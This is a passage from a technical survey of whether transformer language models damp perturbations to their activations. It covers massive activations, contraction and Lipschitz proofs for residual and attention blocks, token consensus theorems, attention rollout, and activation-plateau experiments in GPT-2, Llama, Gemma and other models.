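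Computing V separately for each token confines the problem to the tokens with massive activations. At the first token, the two largest entries give a root mean square of about 48, so RMSNorm reduces a typical entry of 0.2 to 0.004. Later blocks therefore barely respond to a perturbation of the token's other coordinates. This insensitivity is real, but it protects little information, because the blocks get almost the same input from this token whatever the text.

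Massive activations also appear and disappear abruptly, which can make V jump. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them to one or two early blocks that add extreme values. Skip connections carry these values forward until a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, the values are added by the MLP block of layer 7 and cancelled by those of layers 35 and 36. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, instead found that massive activations first appear in the first layer of every model it examined. If a token's norm rises 100-fold and later falls back, V for a constant perturbation falls by a factor of 10,000 and then rises by the same factor, as if the perturbation had contracted and then grown.

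However, the error can grow along with the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the block that creates them multiplies a constant by the square of the input's component along one direction, so a 1% change in that component changes the output by 2%. For an entry of 2,600, that is a change of 52, twice the length of the ordinary token's whole vector in the example above. V would then mostly measure how accurately the model reproduces its own constants. Basu's ratios for Mistral-7B, which also has massive activations, never fall below 0.61, which is far from a ten-thousandfold drop. The error could have grown too, or averaging over tokens could have hidden the jump.

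Massive activations may still affect stability when the measurement excludes them. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these activations keep a network away from points where its response changes abruptly. In a small GPT model, 59% of predictions survived deliberately chosen perturbations. Only 2% survived after the researchers set the four largest activations to zero, compared with 57% after they zeroed four random ones. But zeroing the largest four also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so the experiment can't distinguish a loss of protection against perturbations from general damage to the model.

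A model can also work well without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with explicit bias terms in its attention, and it developed no massive activations but performed as well as the standard version. They are hard to avoid under standard designs. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they formed again in models of 160 and 290 million parameters, even inside a separate channel reserved for the model's answer. Comparing V between models with and without massive activations would mix a difference in internal representation with any difference in stability.

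A better denominator for relative error is each coordinate's standard deviation across prompts. In LLaMA2-7B, this is 141 for the largest entry and 0.3 for a typical one, so a perturbation of 1 is 0.007 standard deviations in the first and 3.3 in the second. This scale also ignores any constant that a layer adds to the activations for every prompt, so growth from such constants is no longer mistaken for contraction. It can still mislead if a coordinate varies widely without affecting the output, and for pruning it makes sense to also report the change in next-token probabilities.

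## Proofs of contraction for attention and residual blocks

A proof of contraction would cover all perturbations and prompts, whereas a measurement covers only those tested. Several papers offer proofs for a residual update, attention or a whole transformer block. How far these proofs apply to a language model depends on their assumptions about step sizes and weights, and on the components they omit.

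### The residual step

Write the update as h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + Δ · f(h_ℓ), with a step size Δ that equals 1 in a real transformer. The Lipschitz constant K of f satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. The one-sided constant λ limits how strongly f pushes two states apart along the line between them:

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ λ‖x − y‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product. If λ is negative, f pulls every pair of states together.

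Let g = f(h_ℓ + e_ℓ) − f(h_ℓ). The perturbation after the layer is e_ℓ + Δg, so

‖e_(ℓ+1)‖² = ‖e_ℓ‖² + 2Δ⟨g, e_ℓ⟩ + Δ²‖g‖² ≤ (1 + 2λΔ + K²Δ²)‖e_ℓ‖²

The λ term is the pull, and the K² term accounts for overshoot. In a differential equation the steps are infinitely small and the overshoot vanishes, so a negative λ is enough for contraction. For a layer with Δ = 1, the bracket is below 1 only if K² < 2|λ|. Since |λ| ≤ K when λ is negative, K must also be below 2.

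For example, let f(h) = Mh with M = [−0.5, −2; 2, −0.5], which pulls states towards the origin while rotating them. Here λ = −0.5 and K² = 4.25. A step of 0.1 multiplies the length of every perturbation by 0.97, but a step of 1 multiplies it by 2.06.

Fein-Ashley derives the same inequality but concludes that ‖e_n‖ ≤ e^(λnΔ)‖e_0‖ after n layers. The last step of the proof replaces the bracket by e^(2λΔ), which Fein-Ashley claims is valid for any sufficiently small Δ. But e^(2λΔ) = 1 + 2λΔ + 2λ²Δ² + …, so for negative λ the replacement fails at small Δ unless K² is below 2λ². The matrix M is a counterexample to the theorem itself, because a perturbation keeps 64% of its size over 32 steps of length 1/32, while the theorem allows at most 61%.

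The repair is easy. Since 1 + x ≤ e^x, the bracket gives

‖e_n‖ ≤ e^((λ + K²Δ/2)nΔ) ‖e_0‖

which approaches the claimed rate as the steps shrink and, at Δ = 1, guarantees decay when K² is below 2|λ|. Fein-Ashley's tests of the theorem use linear systems with ten variables, so they don't show whether any transformer has a negative λ.

No block in a Pre-LN transformer can be a contraction in a fixed norm, whatever its weights. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of a token's vector doesn't change what the block adds to the residual stream, and the shift comes out of the block unchanged. In GPT-2, such a shift passes through every block until the final normalisation removes it, so the map from h_0 to h_L can't contract in any fixed norm either. With RMSNorm, a perturbation that lengthens every token's vector by the same percentage has this effect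 on a single block (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero). These perturbations may well be harmless, but a proof of contraction has to exclude them, for instance by measuring only normalised activations.

### Lipschitz bounds for attention

Even a finite K is not automatic for attention. One attention head turns the tokens x_1, …, x_n into

y_i = Σ_j a_ij V x_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(x_iᵀ M x_j / √k)

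where the value matrix V determines what a token passes on, M combines the query and key matrices that score pairs of tokens, and k is the size of the head. The weights a_ij are positive and sum to 1 for each i.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant K that holds for all inputs. An example with three scalar tokens at −R, 0 and R, and M = V = k = 1, shows why. The middle token gives each token a weight of one third, so its output is 0. Moving it by a small amount q changes its output by approximately q(2R² + 1)/3, so the gain is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The gain grows with R² because the move changes the attention scores in proportion to R, and the resulting changes in the weights are multiplied by token values that are also proportional to R.

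If no token is longer than R, the gain is finite, and a change in the query of token i changes y_i by at most ‖V‖ ‖M‖ R²/√k times the length of that change. For the map on all n tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2024) that the Lipschitz constant on a bounded set grows at most in proportion to √n. Growth at this rate occurs when all n tokens attend to the same one and V is the identity. Moving that token then moves every output by the same amount, so the total perturbation becomes √n times as long, or about 32 times for 1,000 tokens. Language models often show a similar pattern, with attention concentrated on the first token.

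Normalisation keeps the tokens in a bounded set, because it gives each one a length of √d before the trained scale and shift. With d = 4,096 and k = 128, the bound for a change in the query is 362 · ‖V‖ ‖M‖, and converting it to the raw residual stream multiplies it by 1/σ. This is enough for the weak form of ISS that every finite Lipschitz stack satisfies, but the bound is far too large to prove K < 2 unless the weights are tiny.

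### When tokens approach each other

Other theorems concern the tokens within a single forward pass. Suppose that a network consists only of attention and V is the identity. Each layer then replaces every token with a weighted average of tokens, so the tokens move closer together. If they all become equal, the matrix with one token per row has rank 1, which is called rank collapse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas showed in 2021 that attention without skip connections or MLP blocks approaches this state doubly exponentially with depth.

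Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2024), in *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers*, keep the skip connections and the normalisation but leave out the MLP blocks. They treat depth as continuous and each normalised token as a particle moving on a sphere or an ellipsoid. Their term for complete agreement is consensus. Their theorems cover five cases:

| Attention | Heads | Query–key matrix M | Value matrix | Starting positions | Conclusion |
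|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One | Constant, symmetric, positive definite | Identity | Any | Tokens settle at an equilibrium |
| Full | Any number | Varies with depth, bounded, uniformly continuous | Identity | Inside some hemisphere | Consensus |
| Causal | Any number | Varies with depth, bounded | Identity | Almost any | Consensus at the first token |
| Causal | One | Varies with depth, bounded | Constant, symmetric | Inside a fixed hemisphere | Consensus |
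| Causal | One | Varies with depth, bounded | Varies with depth, bounded, symmetric | Inside a hemisphere that moves | Tokens end near consensus |

In the first case, the theorem guarantees consensus only if M is the identity. In the last case, how close the tokens end up depends on how fast the leading eigenvector of the value matrix rotates with depth.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues use ISS to extend the analysis to causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If each token's distance from consensus is ISS with the earlier tokens' distances as its input, then it must become small once theirs have. One can therefore prove convergence token by token, starting with the first, which receives no input from the others.

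Two tokens on a circle make this concrete. With an identity value matrix, the first stays where it is. If the angle between the two is θ and the second gives the first an attention weight a, then

dθ/dt = −a · sin θ

The second token moves to the first unless it starts exactly opposite, which is why the theorem includes the qualifier "almost any". A value matrix of −I would flip the sign, and the second token would move away. Consensus therefore depends on the assumption about the value matrix as well as on positive attention weights.

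The assumptions about starting positions vary in strength. Linearly independent vectors always fit inside some hemisphere, so 100 tokens in 4,096 dimensions would usually satisfy the assumption in the second case. But the fourth case requires all tokens to lie on the same side of a boundary defined by the value matrix. If each token were independently equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that all 100 would lie on the same side would be 2⁻⁹⁹.

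Other work suggests that consensus isn't inevitable. *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers* (2025) considers hardmax attention, where each token attends only to those with the highest score, and notes that the possible equilibria range from fully concentrated to fully dispersed. In *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, Massucco, Del Grande and colleagues (2026) note that clustering results usually assume the same weights at every depth. In their simulations, the tokens stopped moving when the weights stabilized with depth, but formed no lasting clusters when the weights kept oscillating.

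Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2025), in *Consensus Is All You Get*, nevertheless say that all their results point to the convergence of all tokens. A survey from the same group, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), goes further and concludes that large language models exhibit consensus. There is reason for caution, because in the survey's own account of how networks relate to differential equations, adding layers divides a fixed time interval into finer steps, while the consensus theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity.

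The 2024 paper also reports experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, in which tokens converged under more general conditions than the theorems cover. However, tokens can't reach complete consensus by the final layer of a working language model. The model predicts the next token at each position from that position's final vector, so identical vectors would give the same prediction everywhere.

The placement of normalisation may explain part of the gap. The theorems assume that the model normalises each token after adding the attention output, which Pre-LN models don't do. The example of two causal tokens shows the difference when the angle between them is small, the attention weights are equal and each layer adds an update of length about 1. If the model normalises after each addition, the angle shrinks by a quarter per layer, and 0.01% remains after 32 layers. In a Pre-LN model, each layer also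 increases the tokens' length from r to r + 1, so later updates turn them less. Each layer multiplies the angle by (r + ½)/(r + 1), and starting from r = 1, about 20% of the angle remains after 32 layers.

### Agreement between tokens and agreement between passes

Consensus compares tokens within one pass, while e_ℓ compares the same token in two passes, so even complete consensus wouldn't show that perturbations decay. In the causal model with identity value matrices, every token converges to the first. If the first token shifts by a small distance δ, all n tokens converge to its new position, and the total length of the perturbation grows from δ to √n · δ. For 100 tokens, this is a tenfold increase. A small perturbation to any other token dies out, because both passes still converge to the same first token.

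Perturbations can also decay without the tokens converging to a common vector. If each layer replaces token x_i with 0.9x_i + 0.1b_i, where b_i is a fixed vector that differs for each position, all perturbations shrink by 10% per layer and each token converges to its own b_i.

Decay is a problem in the consensus model because many language models begin every prompt with the same special token. If all later tokens converged to it, the final state would be the same for every prompt.

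Massucco and colleagues announce a bound on the distance between two passes that start from different tokens. The bound depends on the squared size of M, summed over depth. Because that sum can only increase, the bound limits how far the passes can separate but doesn't prove that they converge.

### The contraction of attention rollout

Attention rollout is an interpretability method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to each final one. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analyse it with the theory of Markov chains. They average the heads in layer ℓ to get a matrix A_ℓ, mix it equally with the identity to represent the skip connection, and multiply:

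R = ½(I + A_L) ⋯ ½(I + A_1)

Every row of R contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. The Dobrushin coefficient κ(R) is half the largest total absolute difference between two rows. It is 1 if two tokens have no sources in common and 0 if all tokens draw on the same mixture. If each token carries a single number, applying R multiplies the gap between the highest and lowest numbers by at most κ(R).

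The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, which gives the layerwise bound

κ(R) ≤ Π_ℓ (1 + κ(A_ℓ))/2

Biccari and colleagues also prove that, for n tokens, the coefficient of a single factor ½(I + A_ℓ) is at least (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is just under one half when n is large. The coefficient cannot be smaller because half of the factor is the identity.

The bound doesn't guarantee decay with depth. Softmax keeps κ(A_ℓ) below 1 at every layer, but κ(A_ℓ) may approach 1 so quickly that the bound levels off above zero. If κ(A_ℓ) were 1 − 1/ℓ², for example, the bound would level off at about 0.36. A single limit δ < 1 on κ(A_ℓ) across all layers would guarantee decay, because κ(R) would then be at most ((1 + δ)/2)^L.

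They measured κ for rollout matrices averaged over a test set. The transformers were trained to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. The last column of the table gives the value κ would have if all tokens in a layer had identical attention weights.

| Layers | Measured κ | 2^(−L) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
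| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The measured values are only 1.4 to 1.6 times 2^(−L), so they shrink by almost exactly the factor of one half per layer that is built into the definition of rollout. A real skip connection has no such fixed weight. If the identity had a weight of 0.9, κ would still be 0.12 after 20 layers of perfect averaging. The study compares which variables contribute most in trained and untrained models, but it doesn't compare their κ, so it doesn't show that training causes the contraction.

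Rollout also leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the MLP blocks, and Biccari and colleagues say that it doesn't describe the full evolution of the hidden states. Their accuracy results support this caution, because the share of variance in age that the models explained stayed between 68.6% and 69.8% while κ fell about 100,000-fold between 3 and 20 layers. These models average their tokens before predicting, so agreement between tokens would reduce their accuracy less than it would a language model's. Even at κ = 0, R preserves any shift that all tokens share.

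### An incremental-ISS condition for a transformer block

Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, do bound the difference between two runs, and they include normalisation and an MLP. Their transformer helps to fly a simulated drone. It reads the 11 latest observations and sets the costs for an optimiser that plans the next few actions. They model the block as

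u = g(α₁z_k + A(z_k, p_k)), z_(k+1) = α₂u + MLP(u)

where g is layer normalisation and α₁ and α₂, both below 1, weaken the skip connections. The state z_k supplies the queries for the attention A, and the observations p_k supply the keys and values. For two runs that differ by δz_k and δp_k, they derive

‖δz_(k+1)‖ ≤ a‖δz_k‖ + b · max_j ‖δp_j‖

so the block is incrementally ISS if a < 1. The constant is

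a = (α₂ + Π_i ‖W_i‖) · (2(1 − 1/D)‖c‖ / √(σ_min² + ε)) · (α₁ + Γ)

Γ = ‖W_O‖ · Σ_heads (n / (2√k)) · ‖W_V‖ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖

The W_i are the MLP's weight matrices, and W_O, W_V, W_Q and W_K are the output, value, query and key matrices. D is the number of entries per token, ‖c‖ the largest trained scale, σ_min a lower limit on a token's standard deviation, and ε the constant that prevents division by zero. The norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values.

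The index k counts control steps, one for each new observation. The network has only one transformer layer, so the theorem does not cover decay with depth. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer keeps no real recurrent state between steps, and they call z_k a virtual state. In a language model, the keys and values come from the same activations as the queries, so if we reinterpret k as a layer index, p_k = z_k and the condition becomes a + b < 1.

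The condition is very restrictive even without that change. With the paper's D = 128 and ε = 0.1, a trained scale of 1 and σ_min = 0, the middle factor is 6.3, so the other two must multiply to less than 0.16. Even with the attention and the MLP removed, the condition would require α₁α₂ < 0.16, while an ordinary skip connection has a weight of 1. The more usual ε of 0.00001 would raise the middle factor to 627. Γ also grows in proportion to the number of tokens. For a head of size 64, n/(2√k) is 0.69 with 11 tokens and 62.5 with 1,000, and this is then multiplied by the matrix norms. A random 128 × 128 matrix with entries of variance 1/128 has a norm of about 10.

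Marino and colleagues impose the condition through a penalty during training, which encourages a < 1 but does not guarantee it. The penalty seems to help in their setting. Under heavy noise, the drone's steady-state distance from its target was 0.85 m without the penalty, 0.22 m with it, and 0.15 m with a stricter penalty that also covers the drone's response.

### Which assumptions trained language models meet

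Trained language models meet some of these assumptions. Normalisation keeps the inputs to attention in a bounded set, softmax weights are positive wherever the causal mask allows attention, and token vectors usually lie in a single hemisphere. These properties give finite Lipschitz constants and make attention tend to average token vectors, but they don't guarantee contraction.

The assumptions that would imply contraction mostly fail in real transformers. Real updates have a step size of 1, every layer has its own weights, and nothing in training makes value matrices symmetric, let alone equal to the identity. The consensus and rollout results omit the MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer of GPT-2. The Euclidean residual bound requires K below 2, far less than the worst-case block gains that Basu measured in GPT-2 Small. Farid measured single-layer gains well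 above 1 in Pythia, so those layers cannot be contracting in the Euclidean norm.

A weaker theorem might still be provable. It would cover only perturbations below a stated size around the trajectory of one prompt, and would ignore the directions that normalisation removes. None of these papers proves one for a trained language model.

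## Experiments that push activations away from their normal path

No theorem shows that a trained language model brings disturbed activations back to their normal path, so researchers test for recovery experimentally. They change an activation by a known amount partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the result is from the normal path. These experiments can test pushes of any size, whereas a Jacobian describes only the effect of very small ones. In several models, the later layers react weakly to surprisingly large pushes, but sharply once a push crosses some boundary.

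### The standard experiment

Most of the studies follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the reference trajectory.
2. Choose a layer ℓ, a token position (usually the last) and a direction d.
3. Replace the activation at that position with a pushed version.
4. Run the remaining layers, leaving the other tokens' activations at layer ℓ as they were.
5. Compare a late layer's activations, or the next-token probabilities, with those of the reference run.
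6. Repeat with other sizes, directions and prompts, and plot the response against the size of the push.

In step 3, a straight push adds a multiple of d to the activation h, which usually changes its length. A norm-matched push rotates the activation by an angle α instead:

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · d_⊥

where d_⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to h, rescaled to length 1. The perturbation then has length 2 sin(α/2) · ‖h‖, so a rotation by 10° is a relative error of 17% and one by 40° is a relative error of 68%.

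When a straight push is much longer than the activation, the blocks' input after normalisation is mostly the direction of the push, so pushing further hardly changes what the blocks add. Rotating the activation avoids this. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) chose rotations after encountering this problem.

The choice of measure in step 5 also affects the result. Many studies use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that it produces a flat start and a sudden rise even for pushes applied just before the output step, when no layers remain to correct them. This happens because the KL divergence grows with the square of the change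 in the scores when that change is small. If two tokens are equally likely, shifting the gap between their scores by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and shifting it by 1 gives 0.12, which is 96 times as much. Distances between activations grow in proportion to a small push, so a flat start in those distances is better evidence that later layers are correcting it.

### Teleportation

In February 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced whole activations in Llama 3.1 8B, a method they called teleportation. They pooled last-token activations from all layers and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these vary most. They then laid out a grid, typically of 10 by 10 points, on the plane through those directions. They converted each point back into a 4,096-number vector and substituted it for the model's activation at the input to layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31.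 The prompt was always "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

They judged recovery in the same plane, by how much the disturbed paths varied and how close those paths came to the undisturbed one. Paths that started at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. Those from layer 0 often ended far away, and those from layer 31 recovered worst. The abstract and discussion place the self-correction in the lower layers, which fits these results poorly. The result for layer 31 isn't informative, because it is the last of the 32 layers and only one recording point follows the injection.

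A perturbed activation can appear to return to its usual path in the plane without returning in the full space. If the layers rotated the perturbation to a random direction without shortening it, only about 2/4096 of its squared length would remain in the plane. The plotted error would fall to about 2% of its initial size while the real error stayed the same. The plane may also reflect depth more than content, since Fernando and Guitchounts fitted it to activations from all layers together. In that case, updates that are similar for every prompt would carry any state along roughly the usual path.

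Teleportation also overwrites more than the two plotted coordinates. The conversion back to 4,096 numbers sets every direction outside the plane to its average value, which erases any information about the prompt that the activation held in those directions. To test whether the model restores this information, one would compare the length of the full perturbation at the last layer with its length at the injection, over many prompts. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest adding noise or swapping activations between inputs as more realistic tests.

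### Activation plateaus and stable regions

The idea that activations sit in protected neighbourhoods comes from Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They started from the theory of superposition, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature then slightly activates others, so a network that computes with them would need to suppress this interference before it builds up.

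One experiment pushed the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the push had rotated the activation by about 40°. This plateau was missing when the starting activation was artificial, drawn from a normal distribution instead of computed from text. Heimersheim warned that this might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar activations.

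A second finding is less certain. Pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards an artificial one, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to meaningful directions. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that pushing h towards a target also subtracts part of h. When they instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated activations, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result.

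Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They then ran the rest of the model from 50 evenly spaced points on the line between the two activations. For prompts that call for different continuations, such as one ending in "was very" and one ending in "was in", the output stayed close to A's, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. For a pair that differed only in using "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly even rate.

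Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families, and it sharpened during training in the two OLMo models. Before training, the OLMo curves were close to straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the effect. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. The Gemma result is odd because a later study used a Gemma model as its main example.

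These plateaus slope gently rather than being flat. In GPT-2 Small, Giglemiani and colleagues found that the distance at the last layer at first grows in proportion to the size of the push. For pushes towards real activations, the response departed from its initial slope at an average push length of 12 and rose most steeply at about 21, compared with a typical activation length of 56.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The plateaus were flatter and the boundary sharper when more layers lay between the push and the measurement. When they fixed the output of every MLP block at its average over the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, but fixing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model without layer normalisation, although that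 version was fine-tuned from a model with it. Within the MLP blocks, the size of the Jacobian peaked at the boundary.

Finlayson and colleagues extended these findings to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B in October 2026. They rotated from one natural activation to another and measured how strongly a block of several layers stretched each part of the path. Natural activations lay in regions of weak stretching, and a barrier of strong stretching usually separated any two of them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance also lay in a region of weak stretching, but typically in the same one. A randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair between 94% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model.

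### A radius as well as a gain

No single linear gain can describe such a response, as the earlier rule that replaces x with x + 0.2(x − x³) shows. Over 32 layers, the states −1 and 1 stay where they are, so the gap between them has a gain of exactly 1. A tiny perturbation around either state has a gain of about 0.00000008, and one around the boundary at 0 has a gain of 342. A straight push from −1 to 1 starts and ends in the low-gain regions and crosses the high-gain boundary between them.

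Local input-to-state stability fits better. It requires the usual bound only for limited pushes and disturbances:

‖e_ℓ‖ ≤ β(‖e_0‖, ℓ) + γ(max_k ‖w_k‖), provided that ‖e_0‖ ≤ r and max_k ‖w_k‖ ≤ w̄

Here ℓ counts layers from the injection, r is the radius of the protected neighbourhood, and w̄ is the largest disturbance it tolerates at any layer.

For the rule above, one can work out the constants around the state 1. A perturbation e becomes e · (0.6 − 0.6e − 0.2e²) after one layer. If e lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the factor in brackets is at most 0.85. A disturbance of up to 0.075 per layer can't push the state out of this range, because 0.85 · 0.5 + 0.075 = 0.5. Therefore

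|e_ℓ| ≤ 0.85^ℓ · |e_0| + 6.7 · max_k |w_k|, for r = 0.5 and w̄ = 0.075

An initial push of −1.1 lies outside the radius and sends the state to −1 instead, which no version of this bound allows.

For a push near the start of GPT-2 Small, the plateau suggests a radius of about 68% of the activation's length. This is an upper estimate because a local ISS bound must hold in every direction, and a sample of random directions in 768 dimensions will almost certainly miss the most sensitive one, which sets the radius. The standard experiment also applies only one push, so it tests the decay term β but not γ. To measure γ, researchers would have to inject disturbances at every layer.

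### Evidence for feature-specific error correction

If a model suppresses interference between features, it should tolerate a push along a mixture of several features better than an equally large push along one of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026).

Their main model was Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's activation after layer 2 and measured the distance from the reference trajectory at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the peak response of the less responsive direction.

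They then measured the angle for mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂ of two perpendicular directions, with φ from 0° to 90°. Write α₁ and α₂ for the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions and α for that of the mixture. They fitted an exponent p so that

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

When p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone, after adjusting for their different sensitivities. When p is above 2, the boundary bulges outwards, and mixtures need a larger push. If the two directions are equally sensitive, sin α for an even mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times its value for either direction alone.

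They compared three kinds of candidate feature with three baselines. Contrastive directions are differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These directions cover 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. MELBO searches for directions that change a later layer's activations as much as possible. The strictest baseline averages differences between randomly paired activations, so its directions resemble contrastive ones in everything but meaning. The last column of the table converts the median p into the extra push (in sin α) that an even mixture needs.

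| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

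The effect is consistent but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, threshold, response measure, text source and type of push, and repeated the test on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. The result for MELBO is much weaker because its interval almost reaches 2.

As a further control, they gradually rotated 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, and p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. When they did the same in a small two-layer network whose true features they knew, p fell from 3–3.4 for the true directions to 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The modest value in language models could therefore mean that contrastive directions only approximate the real features. But the small network cubes the output of its activation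 function, which makes the result nearly flat for small inputs, so its exponents may not apply to language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values for a similar reason.

The formula also ignores the angle between the two directions' effects at the measured layer, which could give p above 2 even in a purely linear system. Suppose the later layers are linear, both directions have the same gain, and their effects have cosine similarity c. An even mixture then needs a push 1/√(1 + c) times as long as a push along either direction alone. With c = −0.09 that is 4.8% longer, and the fit would give a p of about 2.3 without any plateau. It isn't clear why contrastive pairs should have a negative c on average, but neither the random baselines nor the rotation test rules this out, and the mixtures contain only positive amounts of both directions. Repeating the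 sweep with one direction reversed would test for this, because reversing a direction changes the sign of c.

A direction with an exponent p above 2 isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Four explanations for a plateau

A network may respond weakly to a push for at least four reasons. Later blocks may have learned to correct errors, adding something that cancels part of the perturbation. The perturbation may be diluted, keeping its length while later writes make the residual stream longer. Parts of a block may be saturated, such as an attention weight close to 0 or 1, so that a small push doesn't move them. Finally, the perturbation may persist in a direction without affecting the output.

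The skip connection makes it possible to distinguish correction from saturation. A fully saturated block adds the same vector with or without the perturbation, so the perturbation keeps its original length. A block can shorten the perturbation only if its response opposes it. Both cases can look like a plateau when the response is plotted as a fraction of its maximum, because the jump at the boundary is so large. Janiak et al. and Shinkle and Heimersheim plot relative curves, which can't show whether the perturbation gets shorter. Giglemiani et al. and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use absolute distances, which could show this if compared with the perturbation's original length.

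Dilution alone can't explain the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the MLP outputs, the blocks still added vectors to the stream, but the plateaus disappeared. Shrinking all distances by the same factor also wouldn't change their measure, which was the distance to one endpoint divided by the sum of the distances to both.

The comparison between natural and artificial activations is harder to interpret. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations grow moderately from layer to layer, while artificial ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink, so dilution protects the natural ones more. The artificial activations gradually take on the growth rate of natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. But e_ℓ stays large if a state becomes typical of natural text without returning to the reference trajectory of its own prompt.

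A model's unchanged answer is weak evidence that a perturbation has vanished. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences, disturbing the activations of one sentence with noise or by deleting random entries. Over a range of perturbation strengths, the models could identify the disturbed sentence and still answer simple questions about the sentences. Information about the perturbation therefore still reached later layers even though the answers stayed correct.

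Each pair of explanations needs its own control:

| Explanations | Control that separates them | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or dilution | Fix the MLP outputs, so that the stream grows but can't react | Plateaus disappear in GPT-2 Large |
| Correction or saturation | Compare the perturbation's length before and after the layers | Open |
| Correction or ignored direction | Compare whole late-layer activations as well as outputs | Plateaus appear in both |
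| Dilution or saturation | Vary the size of the push, since dilution alone gives no sharp boundary | Sharp boundaries in many models |
| Dilution or ignored direction | Vary the direction, since dilution weakens all directions equally | Up to about 70-fold differences in KL divergence, according to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
| Saturation or ignored direction | Use the same direction from other starting activations | Weaker plateaus around artificial activations in GPT-2 Small |

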